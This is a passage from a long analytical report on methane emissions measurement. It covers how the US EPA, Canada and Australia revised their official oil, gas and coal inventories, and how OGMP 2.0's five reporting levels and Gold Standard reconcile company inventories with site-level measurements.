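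Norway has taxed the venting and flaring of natural gas since 2015 and, according to the IEA, has the lowest methane intensity of any producer. Its operators have a financial reason to track gas, and they have fewer large accidental releases to overlook. The agreement between Norway's measured and reported emissions is therefore believable, but it is a poor guide to countries that lack the tax and don't maintain their equipment as well.

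### The gap in official reports worldwide

The IEA makes the most widely quoted global comparison. In *Methane data and transparency continue to improve* (2025), it said its estimate was considerably higher than official reporting implied. According to a passage from that year's tracker, reposted by the investment firm Nucleation Capital, the IEA's total for energy-related methane was about 80% above what countries had reported to the UN climate convention. The gap was narrowest in Europe, where countries report regularly and some producers use measurements.

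That 80% comes from comparing official estimates with the IEA's own estimate, which is only partly based on measurements. The IEA has enough measured data for 27 countries, and only four of these (the United States, Canada, Norway and Romania) have ground and aircraft campaigns that cover most of their production. For the rest of the world, it scales American loss rates by the age of a country's infrastructure, its type of operators, its flaring and the quality of its government. This group includes Russia, the third-largest emitter, so there are no measurements to correct the estimate if the IEA has misjudged Russian maintenance.

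MethaneSAT has provided a partial test of the IEA's estimates. It covered at least a quarter of oil and gas output in each of ten countries. For about half of them, the IEA's previous estimates were within the satellite's uncertainty range. The estimates were too high for Algeria, Argentina and the United Arab Emirates, and too low for China and Uzbekistan. The IEA has since adjusted all five, which partly explains why its 2026 edition closely matches the satellite data.

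The disagreement looks much smaller across all human sources, including farms and landfills. Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates emissions from satellite and other data, cites 326 million tonnes a year in countries' reports and 345 million in the IEA's inventory, a difference of 6%. It also cites a satellite-based upper bound of 392 million for 2023. These figures are hard to reconcile with the IEA's often-repeated 80%, which therefore needs to be used with care. If energy emissions of nearly 150 million tonnes are 80% higher than countries report, the gap for energy alone is about 65 million tonnes, more than three times the 19 million between the two totals. Countries may report more than the IEA estimates for other sectors, or the two comparisons may fill in missing reports differently.

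In its 2026 edition, the IEA still finds "a clear gap between bottom-up inventories and top-down atmospheric observations". It puts methane emissions from fossil fuels at 124 million tonnes for 2025, with no sign of a fall. Measurements usually exceed inventories, but the IEA's example from China, the largest emitter, shows the opposite. China has reported 21 million tonnes from coal, a new database of emission factors for individual mines gives 21.4 million, and the IEA estimates 22 million. The satellite-based estimate is around 14 million, a third less than the official figure.

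## How official inventories were revised in the United States, Canada and Australia

Until 2024, EPA published a new edition of its Greenhouse Gas Inventory every spring, with figures for each year from 1990 up to two years before publication. Most editions made modest changes to emission factors or equipment counts. In two editions, however, the changes moved the estimate for the natural gas industry by millions of tonnes, raising it in 2011 and lowering it in 2013.

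### The increase of 2011

The largest change of 2011 concerned liquids unloading, the venting that clears liquid from old gas wells. The 1996 study had derived its factor from average gas production rates. For the new factor, EPA took the depth and pressure of a large sample of wells from a database and calculated how much gas it takes to expel a column of liquid. EPA (2013) later explained that the figure for how long each well vented came from one company in Natural Gas STAR, the agency's voluntary programme for cutting methane, and the figure for how often came from the 1996 assumptions. The number of wells stayed the same, but estimated emissions from unloading rose more than 22-fold.

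EPA also added missing sources to the inventory. Hydraulic fracturing was uncommon when the 1996 team did its fieldwork, so the inventory had no entry for completing fractured wells or refracturing old ones. EPA created one and assumed that crews burned about half of the gas, because states such as Wyoming don't permit venting. It also used 48 measurements of a centrifugal compressor vent that the 1996 team had not measured, which raised the estimate for these compressors by 50% to 100%. Finally, it added gas that escapes through storage tanks when a separator valve sticks open. EPA acknowledged that valves stick in many places, but it counted this gas only in the two regions of Texas for which it had data.

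Together, these changes raised the estimate for natural gas by 47% to 120%, depending on the year. For 2008, the new figure was 10.1 million tonnes of methane, which implies about 4.6 million in the previous edition. In its slides *Natural Gas in the GHG Inventory* (2012), EPA classed the increase from unloading as large and the other three as small. Most of the increase therefore came from the factor for unloading, and a single company had supplied a key input to that factor.

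EPA made the change a year before the Colorado tower study appeared. The new evidence came from engineering calculations, company data and measurements of equipment, not from measurements of the air above gas fields.

### The decrease of 2013

Two trade associations, the American Petroleum Institute and America's Natural Gas Alliance, then surveyed their members, and the results included unloading data from more than 50,000 wells (API and ANGA, 2012). Companies reported shorter releases and much wider use of equipment that limits venting, such as plunger lifts, than EPA had assumed. A plunger lift is a piston that gas pressure drives up the well, pushing the liquid ahead of it.

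EPA used the survey to calculate new factors for each region, with separate factors for wells with and without plunger lifts. This cut its estimate of 2010 methane emissions from unloading from 4.1 million tonnes to 0.26 million. (EPA published the figures as 85.6 and 5.4 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, counting each tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of CO2.) Within two years, the estimate had risen more than 22-fold and then fallen about 16-fold, ending not far above where it started.

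In the same edition, EPA raised its estimate for fractured wells from 0.18 to 0.80 million tonnes. Its old count had covered only coalbed wells in six states and shale wells in Texas. A fuller database added more wells, including those in the Marcellus in Pennsylvania. EPA had also deducted 51% of these emissions in every year back to 1990 to reflect state rules that took effect only in 2008. It now deducted 9% for 2008 and 14% for later years. EPA partly offset these increases by assuming that companies refracture 1% of such wells each year instead of 10%. Across all sources, the estimate for gas production in 2010 fell from 6.0 to 2.7 million tonnes, and the total for the natural gas industry fell from 10.3 to 6.8 million.

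One commenter objected that the survey might not represent all US wells, and the companies that supplied the data had an obvious interest in a low number. In its *Overview of Updates to the Natural Gas Sector Emissions Calculations* (2013), EPA compared the result with the first company reports under Subpart W. Companies had reported the equivalent of 0.29 million tonnes from unloading in 2011, slightly more than EPA's national estimate of 0.26 million, even though small operators don't have to report. The new estimate was therefore probably somewhat low. But the reported total was far below the 4.1 million tonnes calculated with the 2011 factor, so that factor was badly wrong unless the reports missed over nine-tenths of the gas. The check isn't fully independent, because it also relies on data from the companies.

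For fractured wells, the comparison suggested an error in the other direction. Companies reported 0.30 million tonnes, while the inventory estimated 0.80 million. EPA expected some difference because of the reporting threshold, but conceded that it might be missing some of the gas that crews burned. Allen's field measurements, published later that year, implied only 18,000 tonnes from completions nationwide. EPA seems to have corrected one factor and introduced a large error into another estimate in the same edition.

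### How a new method changes old years

When EPA changes a method, it recalculates every year back to 1990. If it changed only the latest year, the series would show a jump that came from the method and not from the industry. EPA (2012) follows IPCC advice in doing this. The effect on methane from natural gas, in millions of tonnes, was as follows:

| Edition | 1990 | 2005 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
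| 2011 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| 2013 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 7.2 |

According to the 2011 edition, the industry's emissions rose by 17% between 1990 and 2009, but according to the 2013 edition they fell by 7%.

EPA's revised estimate fell outside its earlier margin of error. In the 2011 edition, EPA put emissions for 2009 between 8.5 and 13.7 million tonnes, with 95% confidence. The 7.2 million in the 2013 edition is below that range. The range allowed for scatter in measurements and uncertainty in the counts, but not for the possibility that EPA was wrong about how long a well vents. In 2013, EPA applied the same percentages (19% below and 30% above) to the new total, and acknowledged that they didn't reflect the updated sources.

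Recalculation also requires data that nobody collected at the time. The trade associations had gathered their figures in 2010 and 2011, so EPA had to estimate earlier years. It assumed that no well had a plunger lift in 1990 and that the share then rose linearly to the level in the survey. A commenter objected that zero was too low. If so, the inventory overstates both 1990 emissions and the improvement since.

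The reported trend also depended heavily on deductions. Most factors described the equipment of 1992, so EPA multiplied each factor by the equipment count to get "potential" emissions, then subtracted the cuts that companies reported to Gas STAR or that regulations required. In one example from the EPA slides, 71,130 pneumatic devices on transmission lines, at 162,197 cubic feet of gas each per year, had potential emissions of about 0.22 million tonnes of methane. EPA subtracted 0.05 million tonnes from that figure.

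In the 2013 edition, the natural gas industry's potential emissions, which are counted before deductions, grew by 28% between 1990 and 2011. Net emissions fell by 10%, entirely because of the deductions. While preparing that edition, EPA discovered that it had been counting some deductions for the wrong length of time. For example, capturing the gas at one well completion saves gas only once, while replacing a leaky controller saves gas every year.

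### Gathering stations and large accidents

EPA's draft 2014 inventory estimated methane emissions from oil and gas combined at about 7.6 million tonnes for 2012. Lyon argued on behalf of EDF in *Latest EPA Greenhouse Gas Inventory May Not Reflect Full Scope* that this estimate could omit part of the industry's emissions.

The next large revision, in 2016, was upward, and much of it concerned gathering and boosting stations. In a memo on these stations, *Inventory of U.S. GHG Emissions and Sinks 1990-2014* (2016), EPA said that substantial new data had become available, and it revised its estimates accordingly. EPA's *Natural Gas and Petroleum Systems in the GHG Inventory* lists further memos from the same year on transmission, storage and distribution, where field teams had found less methane than the inventory estimated. The increases outweighed the decreases, and the combined oil and gas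 figure for 2013 was roughly 30% higher in the 2016 edition than in the 2015 edition.

An emission factor can't represent a one-time accident, so EPA later began to enter some very large releases individually. One was the leak at the Aliso Canyon gas storage field near Los Angeles, which released about 100,000 tonnes of methane between October 2015 and February 2016. In 2022 EPA added well blowouts, including a 2018 blowout in Ohio that a satellite had observed. These additions are small next to a national total of around eight million tonnes a year, but they show that EPA would use aircraft and satellite measurements when it knew exactly which well or storage field the gas came from.

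### Why EPA kept to emission factors

EPA knew about the studies that contradicted its totals. In the 2013 edition of its inventory, it cited Pétron's Colorado work and asked for advice on how to use such results. It asked whether the measured areas represented all US gas regions, and whether the researchers had measured ordinary operation or an unusually large release. It also asked how to turn such a measurement into an emission factor or an equipment count.

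The IPCC's guidelines supported this caution by treating atmospheric measurement as a way to verify an inventory, not to compile one. A country adds up the emissions from its sources, compares the total with an estimate based on atmospheric measurements, and checks its emission factors and activity data for the cause of any difference. In 2019 the IPCC expanded its advice on these comparisons but still treated them as verification.

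A top-down total would also have been hard to fit into the inventory. Countries report methane from natural gas and from oil under separate headings, and EPA divided natural gas into more than 100 sources. Aircraft measurements over a basin that produces both oil and gas give a single total for everything below. EPA said in its 2012 slides that a key requirement of the UN climate convention was to show how emissions changed over time and where reductions took place.

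If EPA had multiplied its total by 1.5 to match Miller's national study, the result might have been more accurate, but EPA couldn't have told how much of the increase came from tanks and how much from cattle. It would also have had to apply the multiplier to 1990, for which it had no comparable measurements.

Critics could answer that EPA's factors often failed the same tests. EPA worried that a few flights might not represent the country, yet it had based the duration of unloading on one company's wells. It got a consistent series back to 1990 partly by assuming there were no plunger lifts that year. An agency that updates factors one by one can also correct only the sources someone has already thought to examine. Fracturing had become widespread before the inventory had a line for the gas it released. A measurement of the whole basin would have included that gas from the start.

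EPA was probably right not to replace its total with one based on atmospheric measurements, because a total that nobody can divide among sources is of little use for deciding what to repair or regulate. But the agency could have published the atmospheric estimates beside its own and reported the difference as methane it could not yet explain. Readers would then have known that the true figure might be well outside the stated margin of error, as Alvarez's and Rutherford's results later suggested.

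### The editions of 2025 and 2026

EPA compiled the 2025 edition of the US greenhouse gas inventory, which covers emissions up to 2023, but did not publish it by the UN convention's 15 April deadline. According to EDF's *Freedom of Information Act documents for the EPA's greenhouse gas inventory* (2025), the United States had missed this obligation for the first time in nearly three decades, and administrations of both parties had released the inventory until then. EDF requested the report under the Freedom of Information Act, obtained it on 7 May and posted the chapters online.

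David Lyon, the EDF scientist who had criticised the 2014 draft, told CBS News (2025) that the inventory was "one of the most detailed and transparent in the world". His praise is consistent with his earlier criticism. Rutherford and colleagues could trace the missing methane to tanks and equipment leaks only because EPA published a separate estimate for each source.

EPA did not produce a 2026 edition of the US greenhouse gas inventory. It had abandoned the process the year before, and the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability published a substitute on 15 April (Chemnick 2026, *EPA stopped tracking emissions. So this university stepped in*). The Maryland report, *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States*, covers 1990 to 2024 and includes a notice that it is neither an official US inventory nor a submission to the UN. EDF (2026) says that the Maryland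 team used the same methods and data as EPA. The new figures are therefore comparable with the old ones, but they also retain any errors in the emission factors.

The university can't be sure of having the same data every year. EPA says in the introduction to the unpublished 2025 edition of its *Inventory of U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Sinks* that it used company reports to improve several categories, including natural gas. A later team would need those reports to continue. The duty to submit an inventory is also about to lapse, because the United States announced in February 2026 that it would leave the UN convention in February 2027.

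### Canada puts air measurements into its inventory

Canada first used atmospheric measurements to estimate oil and gas methane in the 2024 edition of its inventory. It kept the inventory's source-by-source structure and used the measurements to correct the estimates for particular sources. *Improving Canada's emissions inventory* (Pottens and Seymour, 2024) lists these as liquid storage tanks, compressor buildings, unlit flares, venting at heavy oil sites, and wellheads. The government chose them because their emissions had been especially badly underestimated.

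Canada's approach answers EPA's objection about attribution, but only if the measurements are detailed enough to link a plume to a tank or a flare. A flight around the edge of a basin, like those over Colorado in 2012, couldn't have supplied that. Canada also revised past years, so the new estimates are higher across roughly a decade:

| Province | Increase in estimated oil and gas methane |
|---|---|
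| Alberta | about 26% |
| British Columbia | about 25% |
| Saskatchewan | about 54% |

The revision raised estimated emissions, but the estimates still show a decline. According to the Government of Canada's *Executive summary of the report* (2026), oil and gas methane emissions in 2024 were 46% below their 2014 peak, which the government attributes largely to federal and provincial rules. The government also describes the fall in the industry's total greenhouse gas emissions, from 230 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2014 to 208 million in 2024, as consistent with measured decreases in methane sources.

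The level still matters, because Canada has promised to cut the industry's methane by 75%. If the estimate for the base year is corrected from 100 units to 126, companies have to eliminate 94.5 units instead of 75. Pembina Institute's *Alberta methane data dramatically underestimates emissions levels* reports that the federal estimate for Alberta's oil and gas methane is almost twice the province's own. Alberta wants an agreement under which its rules would apply in place of new federal ones. The institute, a Canadian think tank, argues that an agreement based on Alberta's data would in practice demand much less from the industry.

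It is harder to judge how close the corrected inventory now comes to actual emissions. According to EDF's *New study provides comprehensive estimates of methane emissions*, a later national study found losses of over 2% of the gas produced and confirmed that the new method is much more accurate. EDF also says that earlier studies often found two to five times as much methane as various inventories and government estimates. An increase of 25% to 54% would close only part of a gap that size, although some of those comparisons may have used company or provincial figures lower than the federal ones. EDF has long campaigned for measurement, so its approval of the method is weaker evidence than an assessment by a body with no stake in it.

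### Australia drops a standard factor for open-cut coal mines

Australia's change concerned coal. Large companies report their emissions under the National Greenhouse and Energy Reporting scheme, and the biggest facilities also fall under the Safeguard Mechanism, which sets an emissions baseline for each one. Mines can buy offsets to stay within their baselines, so reporting higher emissions can cost them money.

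Operators of open-cut mines could choose among several methods of calculating their methane emissions. Method 1 applies a statewide emission factor to the mine's coal output, according to the Clean Energy Regulator's *NGER thematic audit program*. Methods 2 and 3 use samples of the gas in the mine's own coal and surrounding rock, and Method 3 has stricter requirements for sampling and independent verification.

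Letting companies choose between the state factor and their own samples could bias the total. *Updates to National Greenhouse and Energy Reporting scheme* (2024), a submission from the research group Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA), explained that companies had a reason to use the state factor where it was low and to take samples where it was high, as in New South Wales.

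Suppose that a state's factor is 0.04 tonnes of CO2 equivalent per tonne of coal, which is the correct average for two equally large mines. The gassy mine emits 0.06 and the other emits 0.02. The gassy mine uses the state's factor (Method 1) and reports 0.04, while the other takes samples and reports 0.02. For every tonne of coal that each mine produces, the two together report 0.06 tonnes and emit 0.08, so the reported total is a quarter too low even though the factor and the samples are both accurate.

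The Climate Change Authority, which advises the government, reviewed the scheme in December 2023 and recommended phasing out Method 1 for open-cut mines. In April 2024, the Department of Climate Change, Energy, the Environment and Water proposed a timetable (DCCEEW, 2024). Safeguard mines that had produced more than 10 million tonnes of coal in the 2023 financial year would stop using Method 1 on 1 July 2025, and other Safeguard mines would stop on 1 July 2026. The Australian Government adopted the phase-out in June through the *National Greenhouse and Energy Reporting (Measurement) Amendment (2024 Update) Determination 2024*. The Clean Energy Regulator's *National Greenhouse and Energy Reporting legislative amendments* confirmed a staggered start from July 2025. Open-cut mines outside the Safeguard Mechanism can still use the state factor.

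The change stopped the largest emitters from picking the lower of two numbers, but it did not make them measure what they emit. IEEFA's *Australia's coalmine methane mirage* points out that companies measure methane directly only at underground mines. At an open-cut mine, the company drills samples to estimate how much gas is in the ground, then uses this as a proxy for how much will escape when it digs up the coal. If the samples come from an unrepresentative part of the seam, the company's reports will be wrong for as long as it relies on them.

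Ember, an energy think tank, objected that the government had taken up only one of the Authority's linked recommendations, which also included better methods, more transparency and investment in Australia's ability to measure methane. In *How an accounting shift could conceal millions of tonnes of coal mine*, Ember argued that changing the method alone could let mines report lower emissions without releasing less gas.

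Ember's analysts later wrote in RenewEconomy that reported emissions at mines using Method 2 had increasingly diverged from coal output. They also estimated from satellite data that Australian coal mines probably emit at least 40% more methane than they report. The divergence doesn't prove that the samples are wrong, because companies may have moved into less gassy coal. The satellite estimate is more worrying, but it covers all mines, so it can't show how much of the excess comes from Method 2. Satellite estimates can also err, and for China's coal they are well below the official figure.

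Gorringe and Morrison (2025), in *2025 National Greenhouse and Energy Reporting (NGER) scheme*, asked the government to phase out Method 2 as well, leaving Method 3, and to check the results against aircraft or satellite measurements. These checks would add the independent comparison that the 2024 decision lacked. The government put a review of Method 2 on its work programme in DCCEEW's *2025 NGER consultation outcomes paper* (2025), and the regulator began auditing mines that use the higher methods.

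Reported methane from Australian coal mines has kept falling. Ember's *Declining emissions in Australia's coal sector mask growing offset use* (2026) attributes the drop in the 2025 financial year largely to disruptions and lower production at major underground and mixed mines, not to measures that reduce emissions on site. The government has since amended the rules for coal mine methane again, and companies must submit their first reports under the new rules by 1 November 2027, according to the Clean Energy Regulator's *NGER legislation amendments*.

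## OGMP 2.0 and its five reporting levels, 2020 to 2026

While governments were correcting emission factors one source at a time, part of the industry agreed to improve its own data. The Oil and Gas Methane Partnership (OGMP) began in 2014 under the Climate and Clean Air Coalition, an alliance of governments and other organisations. In November 2020, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) relaunched it as OGMP 2.0 with the European Commission, companies and other partners. OGMP 2.0 covers the supply chain from wells to city gas pipes and has five levels of reporting.

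A company joins OGMP 2.0 by signing a memorandum with UNEP and pays no fee. It promises to set a target for cutting methane, write a plan for improving its data, and report its emissions by 31 May each year. The report covers the company's assets, which are business units such as a gas plant, an offshore platform or its wells in one basin. It also covers the company's share of ventures that other firms operate.

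Each company chooses its own target, which can be in tonnes or in methane intensity (methane emitted per unit of output). UNEP promotes an industry-wide goal of cutting methane emissions to 60% to 75% below 2015 levels by 2030. Members whose first target ran to 2025 must now set another, for five years at most, according to the plan template of OGMP 2.0 (2026).

Every member company is represented on the Steering Group, along with the European Commission, UNEP and two campaigning organisations, EDF and the Clean Air Task Force. The group decides by consensus, so the companies have a say over the rules they report under. UNEP runs the partnership through its International Methane Emissions Observatory, whose staff review the plans and reports.

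### From one number to a corrected inventory

| Level | What the company reports | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One total for a country, venture or asset | Output multiplied by a generic factor |
| 2 | Separate totals for venting, leaks, flaring and fuel use | A generic factor for each category |
| 3 | A total for each type of source, such as tanks or compressors | Activity data multiplied by generic factors |
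| 4 | The same detail as Level 3 | Measurements, factors or calculations specific to the company's equipment |
| 5 | A Level 4 inventory, checked and if necessary corrected | Level 4 data and independent measurements of whole sites |

The small gas site described earlier had calculated emissions of 5,000 kg of methane a year. At Level 1, its operator might know only that the site produced 2 million cubic metres of gas. The operator multiplies this by a national average of 3 kg per thousand cubic metres and gets 6,000 kg, with no indication of which equipment released it. At Level 2, the operator divides the total into the four categories but still uses generic factors. OGMP 2.0's *Guidance for Upstream Template* (2025) explains that the operator chooses these factors itself, for example from the IPCC's tables.

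The table of controllers, valves, compressor hours and blowdowns used to calculate the 5,000 kg total is essentially a Level 3 report. If the operator then measures its four pneumatic controllers and finds that each emits 300 kg a year, rather than the 500 kg given by the generic factor, the total falls to 4,200 kg and the controllers move to Level 4.

A company can start at any level and report different assets, or different sources at one asset, at different levels. Two OGMP advisers said in Industrial Decarbonization Network's *Navigating OGMP 2.0 and Best Practices for Methane Reporting* that listing every source is among the most common difficulties.

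Companies can report at Level 4 without measuring emissions at the source. In guidance approved in February 2026, OGMP 2.0 (2026) confirmed that they may use detailed engineering calculations and process simulations, as well as direct measurements and factors derived from measuring similar equipment. A manufacturer's figure can also qualify if the company has a procedure for spotting abnormal events and shows that the figure fits the operating conditions. Some methods from the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program can qualify too, although OGMP doesn't endorse all of them. The data must come from the company's own equipment and operations, not from a generic design or the volume of gas handled. Companies don't have to repeat their Level 4 measurements every year.

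This is sensible for some sources. An engineer can probably calculate the emissions from a blowdown better than a crew could measure them. But if a simulation of a storage tank assumes the hatch is closed, it will miss the gas that escapes when the hatch is open. Rutherford and colleagues found the same error in the US inventory.

Level 5 is meant to catch such errors. The company compares its Level 4 inventory with site-level measurements, investigates any difference and corrects the inventory. The measurements can come from the ground, drones or aircraft. Satellites alone are rarely enough, because they detect only large releases and most sites emit less than that, so a site may be emitting methane even when a satellite detects none.

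INPEX, a Japanese producer, combines most of these methods. According to Trend's *INPEX achieves Gold Standard Reporting for methane emissions* (2026), the company builds its inventories from direct measurements, equipment-specific factors and engineering calculations. It then compares the totals at its major higher-emitting assets with independent measurements of the whole facility, some taken by drone.

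### Reconciling 180 tonnes with 300

Suppose that the Level 4 inventory of a compressor station adds up to 180 tonnes of methane a year, give or take 36. The operator also has drones measure the station as a whole, and estimates from their readings that it emits 300 tonnes, give or take 60. If the errors in the two figures are independent, the uncertainty of the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{36^2 + 60^2} \approx 70 \text{ tonnes}$$

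The difference is 120 tonnes, which is unlikely to be due to chance, so the operator has to look for a cause. The operator compares the drones' plume maps with its list of sources, inspects the flare and the tanks with an infrared camera, and reads the control-room logs. It finds a tank vent missing from the inventory and estimates that the vent emits 100 tonnes a year. Adding it brings the inventory to 280 tonnes, and the remaining difference of 20 tonnes is well within the uncertainty.

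The operator reports 280 tonnes instead of 300 because it can assign the 280 to particular sources. It could have matched the drone figure by multiplying every line of the old inventory by 300/180, but that would have raised the correct figures for valves and compressors and still omitted the vent. OGMP's guidance instead directs companies to re-examine only the sources likely to have caused the difference.

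Under the February guidance, an asset can also reach Level 5 if the site measurements confirm the inventory. A company that finds a discrepancy too late to correct that year's inventory can still report at Level 5 if it has a plan to close the gap the following year. Some Level 5 totals may therefore contain an error the company already knows about.

A less precise measurement makes it easier to pass. If the drones' estimate had an uncertainty of 120 tonnes instead of 60, the combined uncertainty would be about 125 tonnes. The 120-tonne difference would then count as agreement, and the operator would not have to search. UNEP's staff can object to a poor choice of instrument when they review a company's plans, so how easily an operator can pass this way depends largely on how strict they are.

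### From a few hours to a year

Suppose the drones in this example visited the station four times during the year, for about an hour each time, and measured 23, 22, 24 and 68 kg of methane an hour. The average is about 34 kg an hour, and multiplying it by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 300 tonnes.

The tank was venting about 45 kg an hour during the fourth visit. If it vents at that rate for a quarter of the year, it emits roughly 100 tonnes. But finding the vent open on one of four visits is weak evidence that it is open a quarter of the time. The true share could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 80%, or between 3 and 320 tonnes a year. To narrow the range, the operator needs other evidence, such as pressure records that show when the vent opened.

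If the ±60 tonnes covers only error from the wind data and the instrument, it is too narrow, because it leaves out the variation between visits. Four readings as scattered as these have a standard error of about 100 tonnes, so a 95% margin would be at least three times as wide as ±60. With that margin, an operator could argue that 180 and 300 tonnes are statistically compatible and never look for the vent.

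Planned releases cause the opposite problem. If a visit coincides with a blowdown that happens five times a year, multiplying that hour's emissions by 8,760 would give an annual total that is far too high. The operator has to subtract the blowdown from the reading before scaling it up, then add all five blowdowns from its logs. It also has to decide whether an unusually high reading was a rare event or a fault that recurs every week.

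OGMP 2.0's *U&R Guidance* (2022) advises operators to use their most robust measurements on the largest sources and to be open about methods and results. But the guidance is not binding on members, according to *OGMP 2.0 reconciliation and uncertainty guidance document*, a page from the Oil and Gas Climate Initiative, a group of large producers. Two careful operators could therefore calculate different annual totals from the same readings.

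Real sites also vary a lot. EDF's *Leveling Up 2025* (2025), an analysis of members' reports, describes surveys at American exporter Cheniere's liquefied natural gas (LNG) plants in which methane intensity varied sixfold. The Brazilian producer Petrobras reported significant difficulty reconciling short measurements with annual inventories.

### What the Gold Standard requires

UNEP awards members a Gold Standard each year. A company can earn it before reaching Level 5, although press reports often treat the two as equivalent. Companies have three years to bring the assets they operate to "Level 4/5" and five years for ventures that others operate. In practice, "Level 4/5" means Level 4 data plus demonstrated efforts to reach Level 5. UNEP recommends that companies start by attempting site-level measurements at about a third of assets or emissions and make progress every year, but it may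 accept less in individual cases. Companies with an acceptable plan but without the data can receive a separate "Gold Standard Pathway" label.

The requirements also leave out minor assets and sources. A company has to bring only its highest-emitting operated assets, which together make up 95% of its operated emissions, to Level 4/5. Within each of these assets, Level 4 must cover sources responsible for at least 70% of emissions, and if it covers less than 90%, the company must explain why. A company that uses both allowances in full has about two-thirds of its operated emissions at Level 4 (0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 0.67).

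The ranking relies on existing estimates, which need only be at Level 3. A tank whose emission factor is far too low will seem unimportant, and the company may never collect better data on it. EPA took the same risk when it used its inventory to decide which sources Subpart W should cover. Site-level measurements can reveal the mistake, but only at the sites where companies take them. For Level 5, a company measures a representative sample of facilities and applies the findings to similar ones. A small sample can easily miss the super-emitters.

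### How much of the industry takes part

UNEP published the partnership's earlier results in an annual report, most recently *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025). On 15 October 2026, it issued a separate OGMP report. Health Policy Watch's *Methane emissions from fossil fuels near record highs* had said the next *Eye on Methane* was expected at the COP31 climate summit in Antalya in November. UNEP's announcement from the summit updated the OGMP figures but did not mention a new edition.

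OGMP 2.0 had 163 member companies in 90 countries, with 43% of the world's oil and gas production, according to the October report. By 12 November it had 164, according to a UNEP statement that Business News This Week reprinted as *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026). The 43% includes production from ventures that members partly own but other companies run. Counting only production operated by members that submitted data, EDF calculated a share of 26% in 2024, up from 16% in 2022.

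OGMP 2.0 also says that 69% of the emissions its members report are now backed by measurement-based data. If this includes everything at Level 4, as seems likely, some of the data also comes from engineering calculations. The headline of ABC Color's *Más de 160 empresas comunican un 69 % de emisiones de metano* (2026) wrongly presents the figure as the share of the industry's methane emissions that the companies report.

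Level 5 is growing faster than membership. In 2024, 238 assets with 7% of world production had reached it, according to a forecast that OGMP 2.0 (2026) published earlier in the year. ABC Color reports that the highest grade, which appears to be Level 5, now covers 16%, more than double the previous year's share. It also reports that 90 companies, with 33% of world production, hold the Gold Standard. In November, however, UNEP said only that a third of production was on track for the Gold Standard, so some of it may not have reached the standard yet.

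The forecast assumes that no company joins or leaves and that members carry out their plans. If so, about a quarter of world production would be at Level 5 by 2027 and 28% by 2030 (rounded to 30% in the accompanying text). Most of the increase should therefore come by 2027, and growth beyond the forecast depends on new members.

| Country | At Level 5, 2024 | At Level 5, 2030 (forecast) | Covered by OGMP 2.0, 2025 |
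|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 32% | 81% | 99% |
| Qatar | 0% | 94% | 97% |
| Brazil | 1% | 92% | 92% |
| Australia | 10% | 42% | 93% |
| United States | 13% | 42% | 50% |
| Turkmenistan | 0% | 1% | 9% |
| Saudi Arabia | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Iran | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| World | 7% | 28% | 43% |

The figures are shares of each country's oil and gas production. OGMP left Russia out of the list because only one company reports from there. Australia's progress seems to match the plans so far, since The Queenslander's *Gas industry urged to pull ’emergency brake’ on warming* (2026) puts 21% of the country's industry at the highest reporting standard.

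Members' totals are harder to check against their actual emissions. Members reported 2.5 million tonnes of methane in UNEP's 2025 report, up from 2 million a year earlier, according to S&P Global. If companies with 26% to 42% of world production emit 2.5 million tonnes, the whole industry would emit 6 to 10 million at the same rate. Measurement-based estimates for the United States alone are roughly 13 to 21 million tonnes.

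The comparison is rough because members count only their own share of joint ventures and some haven't reported yet. Members may also run cleaner operations than other companies. But half of American production is already in the partnership, so cleaner operations are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Most of the emissions in those reports came from assets that had not reached Level 5.

### Why reported intensity falls and then rises

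EDF found in *Leveling Up* that operators at Levels 1 and 2 report the most methane per barrel of oil equivalent. Those at Levels 3 and 4 report less, and the figure rises again at Level 5. EDF calls this pattern the methane "u-curve" and had also seen it in the previous year's data. Measurements have usually exceeded inventories, so one would expect companies to report more methane as their data improve, but this happens only at the last step.

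EDF suggests several reasons for the initial fall: some generic factors are too high, companies repair leaks as they find them, and many have replaced the pneumatic controllers that vent gas. In a summary in *Leveling Up 2025*, EDF analyst Howell (2025) says that generic factors typically understate real emissions. Factors can be too high for ordinary equipment and still understate total emissions if the inventory has no entry for the failures that release the most gas. Moving to Level 4 would then correct the overestimate but still leave out the failures. Similarly, in the American studies, Allen's source-level total was close to EPA's, while Alvarez's site-level total far exceeded it.

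At Level 5, companies measure whole sites and find some of the emissions that earlier estimates missed. Devon, an American producer, reached this level in 2024 after aircraft with laser instruments had surveyed its sites repeatedly. Its reported emissions rose by 309%, and Cheniere's rose by 379%. At Cheniere's plants, ground crews with infrared cameras could not reach the sources of up to 58% of the emissions. Cheniere argues that its methane intensity is still low, at under 0.03% of the LNG it produces.

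But the curve compares groups of different companies, so it could also reflect which companies reach Level 5. Suppose an offshore producer emits 0.1 kg per barrel and reports at Level 4, while a shale producer with thousands of small sites emits 0.4 kg and reports at Level 5. Intensity would then be four times as high at Level 5 as at Level 4, even though neither company had found emissions it had previously missed. This is plausible because American shale producers can easily hire survey aircraft, while Petrobras has few opportunities to get measurement crews onto its platforms.

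Following the same companies over time avoids this problem, and EDF reports that intensity tended to rise when operators moved up to Level 5. The Devon and Cheniere comparisons each use the company's own earlier reports, so differences between companies can't explain their increases. Growth in output is also unlikely to have quadrupled a company's emissions in a year.

Such comparisons can be misleading if a company also changes which ventures it counts. The Italian company Eni moved to Level 5 in the same year, and its reported emissions fell by 60%, mostly because it stopped including ventures that it co-operates with others. Without that change, they would have fallen by 5%. EDF picked these companies as case studies, so they don't show how large the typical increase is.

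The early Level 5 assets also seem unusually clean. OGMP calculates that they emitted about 500,000 tonnes of methane in 2024 while producing just over 20 exajoules of oil and gas. That is an intensity of around 0.1% in energy terms, 10 to 20 times lower than estimates of the global average. If cleaner assets tend to reach Level 5 first, the effect of site-level measurement on reported emissions could be larger than the curve suggests. That depends on whether these assets are also cleaner than members' Level 4 assets, which can't be inferred from the global comparison. The 0.1% figure covers only the assets that companies chose to reconcile first, so it can't be used to predict what the rest will report.

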